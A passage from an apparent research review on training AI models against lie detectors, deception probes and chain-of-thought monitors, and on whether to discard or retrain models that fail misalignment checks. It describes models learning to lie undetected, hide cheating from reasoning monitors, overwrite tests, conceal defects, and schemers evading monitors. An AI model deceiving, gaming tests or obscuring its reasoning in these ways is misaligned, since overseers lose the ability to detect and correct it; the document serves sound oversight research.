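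where x is the prompt, r is the reward and π₀ is the reference model. An answer that earns one point more than another therefore has its relative odds multiplied by e^(1/β). Suppose the reference model writes one undetectable lie for every 100 truthful answers, and the lie earns 2 while the truth earns 1. With β = 1, the best model writes about 3 lies per 100 truthful answers. With β = 0.2 it writes about 148, and with β = 0.1 about 22,000. A real run stops short of this ideal and uses a learned reward on a different scale, but the example shows how a modest change in β can turn a mostly honest model into a mostly dishonest one.

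Cundy and Gleave saw a similar effect. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, models trained with a β below 0.05 deceived in about 90% of answers without being caught, and raising β moved deception towards zero. With a detector that caught about 91%, β mattered much less. The least constrained models also wrote strange, repetitive text. At β = 0.001, every answer opened with the same cautious phrase about "initial reports".

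The penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, so it protects honesty only if the reference model is fairly honest. If the reference model is dishonest, the penalty makes that dishonesty harder to train away. Cundy and Gleave doubted that developers of the most capable models could use a strong penalty, since recent training methods for reasoning models use increasingly low values of β, the penalty's weight.

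### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and on Qwen models with up to 32 billion. A fixed β lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts, so they adjusted β automatically to keep the KL divergence near 0.15. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama to 14% for the largest. The researchers could afford only one run at 405 billion weights, but the trend held without that run for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies.

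Part of the improvement came from how honest the models were at the start. Before this training, the smallest models deceived in about 80% of their answers and the largest in fewer than 20%. With detectors that missed at least a fifth of lies, larger reward models became better at favouring the lies that the detectors missed. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the larger models' initial honesty compensated for this. The result is encouraging for developers who begin with a mostly honest model, but it is weak evidence about a large model that begins with a strong tendency to deceive.

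They also fitted new probes to the trained 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. The rate of undetected deception changed no more than it varied between runs. If the models had evaded the old probe mainly by shifting their activations, a new probe should have caught more of their lies. The models therefore seem to have evaded detection mainly through what they wrote, as one would expect when the detector affects them only through a reward for text.

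False alarms were a more practical problem. Detectors trained on a different dataset still led to fairly honest models, but for Qwen they flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. A detector trained on other models' answers also worked poorly on a model's own answers. For the 8-billion-weight Llama, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers when set to catch a high share of lies.

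False alarms matter most in a simpler version of the method, which drops the expert and penalises every flagged answer. Training can then push an honest model to evade the detector, because some of its truthful answers lose reward. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary tests, one such run with a detector that caught about 95% of lies produced a much more deceptive model than the other runs did. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no general harm of this kind. Even when their detector flagged about half of truthful answers, the simpler version did about as well as the one with an expert.

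### Putting the probe directly in the reward

In these lie-detector experiments, the probe influenced only the labels. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) instead put deception probes directly in the reinforcement learning loop. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, this can produce obfuscation, but a strong enough limit on drift or a large enough probe penalty prevents it.

A heavier penalty can help even though it also increases the reward for evading the probe. Suppose a coding model earns a reward of 1 whenever its program passes the tests. Cheating always passes, while honest attempts pass 40% of the time. The probe gives cheating an average score of 0.9 and honest work a score of 0, and the developer subtracts λ times the score from the reward.

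| Weight λ | Average reward for honest work | Average reward for ordinary cheating | Reward for a cheat that scores 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, ordinary cheating earns more reward than honest work even though the probe detects it. The model keeps cheating, so it has many chances to find a cheat that the probe scores low. With λ = 1, honest work earns more than ordinary cheating from the start, and the model may stop cheating before it finds a cheat that evades the probe. But the evasive cheat would still earn the most if the model found it. The heavier penalty works by changing which behaviour the model learns first, so the honest solution has to be easy to find, and the penalty offers less protection the more the model explores.

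*RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) stress-tested activation monitors and found that models can learn to evade them, sometimes including monitors not used in their training.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the same kind of subtraction on milder traits. They rewrote 5% of a model's training data to teach it traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or avoiding conflict, then tried to stop it from learning them. Subtracting a score for the trait from the reward substantially reduced the trait, as did steering during training and a prompt that explained the trait away. The size of the effect varied by trait. The researchers judged success by the models' answers, so the results show that the method can block a trait but not whether a probe for that trait remains accurate afterwards.

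### Differentiating through the probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, on toxic online comments. They added a frozen toxicity probe's score to the loss and backpropagated through the probe. In a separate DPO experiment, the model wrote five answers to each comment before training, and they used the probe's scores to pair the least toxic answer with the most toxic. For comparison, they repeated this with an ordinary text classifier instead of the probe.

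After training, two kinds of probe were tested on how well they could separate toxic from harmless answers. Held-out probes had played no part in training, and new probes were fitted to the finished model.

| Training | Toxic answers | Held-out probes, AUROC | New probes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, gradient through one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
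| DPO, text classifier chose the pairs | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chose the pairs | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |

The gradient weakened the probe only slightly. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for the same type of probe after fine-tuning without the penalty, and a new probe made up the difference. But the penalty also had little effect on behaviour. The difference between 38% and 35% is three answers in a test of 100, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a gradient through a probe is strong enough to change behaviour.

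More surprisingly, with DPO, training on the text classifier damaged the probes more than training on a probe did, even though the classifier did not use the model's activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training the model to tell apart answers the probe had ranked helped preserve the features the probe uses. If the result holds up, keeping a probe out of training will not always keep it accurate, because training on behaviour can also change the activations it relies on. However, Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once, on a very small model, and describe their results as noisy.

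Wehner and Fritz think fine-tuning lowered their probes' scores for all answers but largely kept the answers in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it can stay high while a probe with a fixed threshold misses many more toxic answers. An auditor who reuses a probe after training should therefore set its threshold again on fresh labelled examples.

### Comparing the conditions

| Experiment | How the score reached the model | Detector accuracy | Limit on drift | Behaviour after training | Probe after training |
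|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Reward, no gradient | AUROC 0.94 for the classification probe | Original model also rated legibility and relevance | 10% fewer hallucinations from the model alone | Reward probes picked equally good responses |
| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO | Labels, then a reward model | Caught 57% or 95% of lies | β = 0.1 | 93% or 8% lies | Nearly all lies passed in the 57% case |
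| Cundy and Gleave, DPO | Labels | Caught 82% of lies | Changing β had little effect | 15% lies | Raised scores, but hard to separate without false alarms |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Labels, then a reward model | Caught 99% of lies | KL divergence near 0.15 | 34% undetected lies for the smallest Llama, 14% for the largest | Refitting changed nothing |
| Wehner and Fritz, fine-tuning | Gradient through the probe | AUROC 0.97 after fine-tuning without the penalty | One pass through 10,000 examples | 35% toxic answers, against 38% without the penalty | Refitting recovered the small loss |

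The best-controlled comparisons are of detector accuracy and β. Cundy and Gleave varied each while holding the other settings fixed, and both had large effects on GRPO. But changing a detector's threshold to catch more lies also leaves fewer undetected lies in the labelled data, so the reward model has fewer examples from which to learn which lies escape detection. Cundy and Gleave think this partly explains why accurate detectors produce honest models. If so, a much larger dataset might weaken this effect, because even a 1% miss rate would leave many undetected lies.

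GRPO and DPO used the same labelled data, but they differ in several ways besides exploration, including the separate reward model. The comparison across model sizes controls for drift but not for how honest each model was at the start. Wehner and Fritz's two DPO runs differ only in what was used to choose the preference pairs. Their fine-tuning and DPO experiments, however, differ in almost everything, so comparing those experiments cannot isolate the effect of a gradient through the probe.

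These experiments leave two of the main disagreements untested. The probes in the table all stayed fixed during training, and researchers refitted them only afterwards, if at all. So the results can't settle whether repeated refitting would remove a concept or make it unreadable, as Nanda fears. They also don't show how much the frozen copy of Gemma contributed to Goodfire's success. Measuring that would require a matching run in which the reward probes read the activations of the model in training.

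### Stronger tools and deceptive models

Detection rates had a large effect, so a better detector should help, but the model being trained will improve too. Better reward models made it easier to find what a detector missed, and a more capable model might find it in fewer attempts. A test of one linear probe on one model shows only how well that probe works against that model, and the result could change with a better probe or a more capable model. Such a test also provides limited evidence about the tools that relaxed adversarial training needs, since those tools would have to judge a model's behaviour on inputs that nobody can produce.

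The lies in these experiments were also unusually easy to identify. In DolusChat, every lie contradicts something in the conversation, so a careful reader with the full context could catch it without a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that probes should have a greater advantage when the deception depends on information outside the conversation, but they tested neither this case nor models that reason at length before answering. Researchers have begun to build more natural tests, in which models learn to cheat during ordinary reinforcement learning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* introduced three, including a coding task in which a small model can overwrite its tests and a medical chat in which it can earn reward through flattery.

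Deceptive alignment is a different problem. The models that evaded Cundy and Gleave's detector did so because training rewarded answers that passed it. There is no sign that they understood the detector or wanted to protect a goal. A deceptively aligned model would protect its goal by answering honestly throughout such training. A probe that scores each answer for lying would then have nothing to penalise, and the model could finish with a high reward and its goal intact. Changing that goal would require a training signal from a tool that detects the goal or the reasons behind the good behaviour. The tool would have to read the model's own activations, and training could also make its readings less reliable.

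## What training on written reasoning has shown

Companies have more practical experience with a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, than with probes. For their largest models, they have had to choose between reading the reasoning to check the model and rewarding the model for reasoning that looks good.

### How written reasoning resembles activations

In reinforcement learning for reasoning models, the grader normally scores only the final output. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training then changes the reasoning only to improve the outputs, much as it does with activations. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training would penalize in an answer. When a model exploits a flaw in a task, its reasoning often includes explicit statements of this, such as "Let's hack".

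When a hard task takes a long enough chain of steps, a language model has to write out some of its reasoning. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. On easier tasks, models don't need to write out their reasoning but tend to do so anyway, and Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency a less robust basis for monitoring.

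Written reasoning also differs from activations in that it is part of the model's output. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, so training the model on how its answers should look can also change its reasoning. The reasoning may leave out what actually led to the answer, and its words could in principle come to have meanings that people cannot decode. Its great advantage is that anyone can read it without fitting a probe.

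### Penalising suspicious reasoning

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported the best-known experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They gave a model coding tasks in which it could cheat, such as by making the tests pass without writing the code they were meant to test. A second language model, the monitor, detected cheating more effectively when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only its actions. In later tests, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

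The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts that the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. Training on the verdict made the monitor less useful as an independent check, and the cheating continued.

Josh Levy, a commenter on the study, objected that its design made hiding the cheating the model's easiest response. The monitor used in training could read the model's reasoning but not its code edits or commands, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning. Suppose the model receives a reward of 1 when its program passes the tests, loses 1 when the monitor detects cheating, and passes 30% of the time when it works honestly. Cheating openly then earns 0, honest work averages 0.3, and cheating with innocent-looking reasoning earns 1. If the monitor also read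 the code and caught 80% of the cheating that the reasoning hid, hidden cheating would average 0.2, less than honest work.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that tested a similar idea. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws into code while evading monitors. When the model trained against either a monitor that saw only the output or one that also saw the reasoning, it found ways to use its reasoning to succeed more often. When it trained against both at once, it could not do this without alerting the monitor that saw its reasoning. This is evidence for using varied monitors, but it comes from one model that is now old.

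Kaufmann and colleagues propose a more general rule in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*. They divide the reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the reasoning. The two conflict when a high output reward requires reasoning that the other part penalises, as in Baker's experiment. They predict that conflicting rewards make reasoning less informative, unrelated rewards do not affect it, and aligned rewards make it more informative. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did reduce monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning) and were also hard to optimise.

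### Rewards that never read the reasoning

OpenAI's proposed remedy was to train only against monitors that see the output and not the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can still lead a model to hide bad behaviour from a monitor of its reasoning. One cause is generalisation, since a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. The other follows from how reinforcement learning works. Let x be the task, z the reasoning, o the output and r(o) a reward that depends only on the output. Training follows the gradient

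average of r(o) · [∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(o | x, z)]

The first term in the brackets changes the reasoning, even though the reasoning is not an input to r. Suppose safe-looking reasoning leads to a safe-looking output 90% of the time, and reasoning that mentions a cheat leads to one 50% of the time. Safe-looking reasoning then gets more reward on average, so training makes it more common whether or not the model has stopped cheating. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* proposes a mitigation for each cause.

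A model can learn to hide its reasoning even without being rewarded for it. Haskins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and would have the model shut down for concealment. None contained an example of disguised reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reproduced the experiment in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. The model denied the defect in 55.6% of the cases where there was one, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. Keeping a monitor out of the reward may therefore not prevent a model from hiding its reasoning if the training text teaches the model about the monitor.

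### What the companies decided

Korbak and colleagues include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among them Baker, Hubinger and Nanda. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version.

The paper does not call for a ban on training the reasoning. It says a developer might be justified in using such training if it greatly improved a model's alignment and only slightly reduced monitorability. It warns that a firm commitment to preserve reasoning in its present form could rule out better safety methods. It makes no recommendation on whether to show users the reasoning, because embarrassing passages could create pressure to train it to look safe.

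According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, the company does not train against any monitor that reads the chain of thought or activations, with two exceptions. One is a technical error. The other is that Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models for fine-tuning, and filters with access to the reasoning selected some of those transcripts. The earlier models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

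Anthropic also tested how much its monitoring of training depends on this policy. Researchers took transcripts of cheating that the monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to make the cheating less noticeable. After one rewrite, the monitor still detected every type of cheating often enough to rate it a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and see the monitor's explanations between rounds, about 40% of the types fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. Its confidence in the monitor therefore depends partly on continuing to follow that policy.

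OpenAI relies on monitoring the reasoning as one of several layers of protection, and has built a system that automatically detects when a grader used in training can see that reasoning. Google DeepMind has worked on both kinds of monitoring and has put probes into production. The company's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* says that empirical work on monitoring became a priority a couple of years earlier, when many people thought written reasoning was unfaithful. According to Anwar and colleagues' summary, the company's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found that the model generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to.

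### Reasoning exposed by accident

Even a company that decides to keep reasoning out of the reward can fail to do so. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three cases at Anthropic. Graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because the company's priorities about avoiding this were unclear. A technical error later exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. A separate error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

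The 8% came from operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Anthropic does not know how much this changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that someone could have noticed the 8% error in a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks. A developer can take random attempts from training, change only the reasoning in each and see whether the reward changes. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on the reasoning, so preventing the error had not been a top priority. It praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same mistake.

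OpenAI then scanned its own past training runs and found that it had made the mistake too. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses the company's account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that saw the model's reasoning scored 1.5% of attempts, and OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on its scores. The model's monitorability score, a measure from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that score.

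The Redwood reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure had raised. Much of the remaining concern comes from the size of the training run. OpenAI's comparison could have missed a change in 1% of the grader's verdicts. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, a change of that size could mean that the reasoning influenced the reward for as many as 1.5 billion tokens of training.

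The reviewer also imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that marks down only those. The grader would then penalize about 15 attempts in every million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, but 15 follows from its own percentages. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while its monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning, nearly all with more affected samples than in the released models, and found no substantial change. But it measured other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, which training may alter at a different speed.

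The reviewer tentatively gives a 3% chance that the error taught the models to stop mentioning such goals, or taught them something similarly worrying. A monitor might still catch a harmful action, since a model would probably have to reason about how to carry it out. An auditor looking for bad goals before the model had acted on them would lose more than the monitor.

Redwood doubts that accidentally grading a small amount of reasoning is the main threat to monitorability. Companies fine-tune new models on the outputs of old ones, which can pass on uninformative reasoning, and rewarding a model's outputs also affects its reasoning. Redwood thinks either could matter more than the accidental grading.

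### For and against training on the reasoning

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours being more open to such training, although its author thinks losing monitorable reasoning would make a loss of control over AI significantly more likely. Many dangerous plans seem to require long chains of steps, and the author believes current models can work through little of such a chain without writing it down.

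The risk of training on a model's written reasoning seems to depend on what the training rewards. Penalising reasoning that reveals cheating is among the worst options, because a model that still gains from cheating can avoid the penalty by leaving the evidence out. Rewarding reasoning for being easy to read and the first stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment both seem less risky. In that first stage, a model learns from reasoning and answers that another copy wrote while consulting safety rules. In the original version, the judge in the later reinforcement learning stage did not see the reasoning.

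The commenter on Nanda's post who argued for a held-out detector was less comfortable with deliberative alignment. He objected that OpenAI used the method without showing that it avoids obfuscation, even though the company had already published evidence that training on reasoning can cause obfuscation.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* makes the argument against with a simple model. Training removes every schemer (a model that secretly pursues its own goals) that the monitor can catch, and does not otherwise favour honest models or skilled schemers. Suppose that 70% of possible models are aligned, 25% are schemers that the monitor would catch and 5% are schemers that it would miss. After training,

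P(aligned) = 70 / 75 ≈ 93%

P(undetected schemer) = 5 / 75 ≈ 7%

Training makes a good result more likely, but it raises the chance of the worst result from 5% to 7%. A developer who had only monitored the model would have caught the dishonest 25% and could have refused to release those models. The post therefore concludes that developers should almost never train against a monitor for scheming. But the 7% figure depends on how training generalises. If training made all 25% honest, the risk would stay at 5%. If it taught a fifth of them to evade the monitor and made the rest honest, the risk would double to 10%.

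### Making reasoning more informative

Anwar and colleagues tried training on the reasoning without using a monitor's verdict. For each task, the model writes n pairs of reasoning z and output o. Training rewards reasoning that makes its own output more predictable than the other pieces of reasoning do:

rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log(average over k of π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Suppose there are two pairs of reasoning and output, and the first output is a single token. If that token has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other pair's reasoning, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47. If the probability is the same after both, the reasoning doesn't help predict the output and the reward is 0. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece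 of reasoning, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor, then applied their method. They identified the cheating with hidden tests.

| | After training against the monitor | After the new training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Attempts that really solved the task | 11.2% | 48.6% |
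| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other attempts that it wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, because the new training favoured reasoning that already led to correct code. The reasoning also became more than four times longer, but rewarding length alone to the same extent raised the monitor's detection rate only to 3.9%. In the experiment with concealed product defects, the method cut denials from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials.

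These results suggest that developers can repair some of the damage, and that training on reasoning does not have to make a monitor less effective if the reward does not depend on the monitor's output. But the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating on the coding tasks. Anwar and colleagues say more work is needed to learn whether the gains persist under further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

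### From text to activations

The incentive that made the monitor unreliable in Baker's experiment would also exist if a model were trained against a probe. Anwar and colleagues treat written reasoning as another intermediate representation, which a model learns because it helps produce the output. On this view, a monitor of either text or activations works only if training happens to preserve the information it needs.

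Training pressure affects written reasoning and probes differently, however. A penalty on reasoning acts on the same tokens that contain the evidence, so training can directly make incriminating words less likely. When a probe's score is used as a reward, as in the lie-detector experiments, training also acts mainly on the text, so the comparison with written reasoning is fairly close. The comparison is much weaker when the developer differentiates through the probe, and experiments that only reward text are then a poor guide to the result.

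Models can reread their written reasoning but not their activations, so they probably have less control over their activations. OpenAI found in 2026 that models struggle to control even their written reasoning. Anthropic tests whether models can secretly complete a second task while a monitor watches. When reasoning at length, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time, and Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time. Limited control over activations gives some protection against deliberate evasion, but gradient descent can change activations even if the model can't control them.

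A model can also leave a plan out of its text, at least when it doesn't need to write the plan down, but it cannot act on a plan that is nowhere in its activations. Training can only make the plan harder to read there, and one of the other tools that Nanda lists might still find it. But activations also offer more room to hide a plan, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the activations at a single layer can take up thousands of times as many.

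Text and activations are also not independent. Anwar and colleagues used a linear probe to predict, partway through a model's reasoning, whether its answer to a harmful request would be safe. On HarmBench requests, their training raised the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe answers and on unsafe ones) from 71.4% to 80.2%, although the training never used the probe. On SORRY-Bench, it rose from 68.5% to 73.6%, but training that rewarded only longer reasoning reached 71.9%. If training can improve both kinds of monitor at once, it may also be able to damage both. A developer who trains on written reasoning and keeps probes as the independent check would therefore need to retest the probes after training, using examples where the right answer is known from another source.

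## What to do with a model that fails the check

Keeping a tool out of training helps only if the developer acts on what it shows. But every response to a failed check lets some information about the tool into training. The developer can discard the model and train a new one, find the cause in the data or training tasks and fix it, go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that passes, or train the model against the tool's reading until it passes.

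### Discarding a model or penalising it

Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that discarding models that fail a misalignment detector differs in kind from training against it. He imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned AI. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because every misaligned model that fails it has almost the same weights as a misaligned model that passes.

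If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the loss, MacDermott expects about 10% of the resulting models to be aligned, the same as with no test, because training would make the small change needed for the test to miss a problem it would otherwise detect. Suppose the developer instead saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and tries another random idea. Out of 100 ideas, 10 would produce aligned models, and 9 of those would pass. So would 9 of the 90 misaligned models, so half of the accepted models would be aligned.

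He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster saying that he will give the same test on the next corner. The first person to see it speaks no French, gets the translation from ChatGPT and takes the money.

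The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a guess about gradient descent, as MacDermott acknowledges. The pseudonymous writer williawa gives a reason to believe that guess in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (2026). Reward hacking probably depends on circuits all over a model, while a probe reads a single direction. Gradient descent can rotate one representation much more easily than it can rebuild large circuits.

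*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that the outcome depends on more than closeness. If the ordinary loss already favours the misaligned model that fails over the one that passes by 10 units, a penalty of 1 unit will change little. If the ordinary loss barely distinguishes the two, the same penalty could push training towards the one that passes. The outcome also depends on whether an aligned model is nearby.

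### A worked example

In the earlier Bayes' rule example, 20% of runs produced a misaligned model, and the check caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones. About 2.6% of the models that passed were misaligned. If the developer discards every model that fails, it takes about 1.28 runs on average to get one that passes.

Now suppose the developer makes 1,000 runs and, instead of discarding the 220 flagged models, trains them against the check until they pass. The 40 good models among them stay good. Of the 180 misaligned ones, training fixes half and leaves the other half misaligned in ways the check can't detect. All 1,000 models now pass, but 110 are misaligned: the 20 that the check originally missed and the 90 that training failed to fix. That is 11%, more than four times the share if the developer had discarded the flagged models.

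Let h be the share of flagged misaligned models that hide the problem, m the share of misaligned models that the check misses, and N the number of runs per accepted model under discarding. The two policies leave the same share of misaligned models when

h = (N − 1) × m / (1 − m)

The break-even share here is 0.28 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 3%, so training does better than discarding only if fewer than about 3% of the flagged misaligned models hide the problem. In MacDermott's example, N is about 5.6 and the break-even share is about 51%. His preference for discarding therefore depends on his assumption that training would repair almost nothing.

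Nobody knows h for a frontier model. In the experiments with lie detectors, the result depended heavily on the detector and the training method. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review from July 2026, describes a more encouraging case. Researchers trained a model on programming problems and gave it access to the function that graded it. A penalty based on the output of a probe that was only about 80% accurate eliminated reward hacking in all runs, though a minority of runs showed signs of evasion. However, that penalty applied throughout training, and repairing a finished model may be harder because the model has already learned the bad behaviour.

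### When good models are rare

Discarding models that fail the check looks much worse if 95% of runs produce a misaligned model. Out of 1,000 runs, about 48 good models and 95 misaligned ones would pass.

| | 20% of runs misaligned | 95% of runs misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned share after discarding | 2.6% | 67% |
| Runs per accepted model | 1.28 | 7.0 |
| Misaligned share after training, if half hide | 11% | 52% |
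| Break-even value of h | 3% | 67% |

Selecting models that pass the check cannot make up for training that rarely produces good ones. In that case, training against the check gives better odds of getting a good model, but a developer should not want to release a model from either process and needs a better way of training models.

MacDermott wrote his post to answer the view that a developer who detects misalignment must either pause AI development or train against the detector. Discarding the model is a third option, but he accepts that it works only if a reasonable share of models are aligned. If only 1% are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes still has only a 2% chance of being aligned.

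The reply to MacDermott describes how training on a measure could increase the supply of aligned models. A developer asks a weak model whether it is aligned, keeps only models that say yes, and then trains them in a way that makes it easier for honest models to become more capable. By the end, the model may be clever enough to lie, so its answer is useless as a test. But asking the question early, while the model was still forming its values, might have helped to align it. The reply also gives an example of a harmful measure, rewarding models for confessing few mistakes, which could favour models that never admit any over mostly aligned ones that report small faults.

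### Runs that fail together

This section has so far assumed that each run has a separate chance of going wrong. A commenter on MacDermott's post expected real training ideas to be much more likely to succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. Another reason, given in the reply, is that the same community, or even the same people, will have produced all the ideas. Successive runs may also differ in only a few settings.

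In an extreme case, there is a 20% chance that the training recipe always produces misaligned models and an 80% chance that it always produces good ones. The check has the same error rates as before, and its errors are independent from run to run. The developer repeats the recipe until a model passes.

| Failed runs before the first pass | Chance that the accepted model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% |
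| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 90% |

Each failure makes it more likely that the recipe is bad, so a later pass is more likely to be an error. A developer who keeps rerunning the recipe until a model passes will accept a misaligned model 20% of the time, the same rate as with no check, because even a bad recipe eventually produces a model that passes. Real training runs fall somewhere between this case and full independence from one another. The developer therefore needs to know how many earlier models failed, and should usually change the recipe after a failure instead of running it again.

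The reply recommends using a good test on expendable training runs to learn which training ideas are bad, then dropping those ideas instead of repeatedly drawing from the same list.

### Tools that share blind spots

Another commenter suggested that several decent, independent detectors could be as good as one very good one. If the developer in the worked example adds a second tool with the same error rates but unrelated errors, 2 misaligned models and 722 good ones pass both, so about 0.3% of accepted models are misaligned. If the second tool catches only half of the 20 misaligned models that the first missed, the figure is about 1.4%, and if it misses the same 20, it adds no protection.

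In practice, different monitors can miss the same failures. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested several kinds of monitor on failures unlike those in the monitors' training data. Combining monitors that classify harmful text with detectors of unusual inputs consistently caught more failures. But on some tests, including insecure code and deception in function calls (requests a model makes to other software), every method caught less than 20% of the misaligned cases.

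*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* points out that when training targets one transparency tool, other tools can lose accuracy along with it. Two tools that work well on models that haven't had this training may therefore not work well on models that have.

### The cost of another run

Discarding a frontier model is expensive. The reply to MacDermott describes a hypothetical organisation that can afford to throw away only a few runs at $10 billion each. At that price, the developer in the worked example would spend an average of $12.8 billion per accepted model, or about $70 billion if 95% of runs were misaligned. If the developer could afford three independent runs, the chance that all three would fail the check is about 1% in the worked example and 63% with 95% of runs misaligned.

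A developer that can afford only one run may be tempted to accept a model that fails. In the worked example, 82% of flagged models are misaligned. If they were trained against the check and half of the misaligned ones learned to hide their misalignment, 41% would still be misaligned. That is better than releasing them unchanged, but far worse than the 2.6% among models that passed the first time. According to the reply, on such a tight budget, how training affects the odds of a good first model matters more than keeping the test accurate.

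The developer could also decide not to release the model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends this if the check finds scheming, and is more willing to train away sloppy work and reward hacking. A company that thinks delay is very dangerous might still want to deploy a model it has caught scheming. The developer should therefore decide before the audit which findings would stop a release, while it is not yet under pressure from the cost of a finished training run.

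### Choosing among checkpoints

Going back to an earlier checkpoint costs much less than starting again and lets developers run the check while the model is weaker. According to the reply to MacDermott, discarding models at that stage would probably work better than waiting until the end of training, when they may be more able to fool the check.

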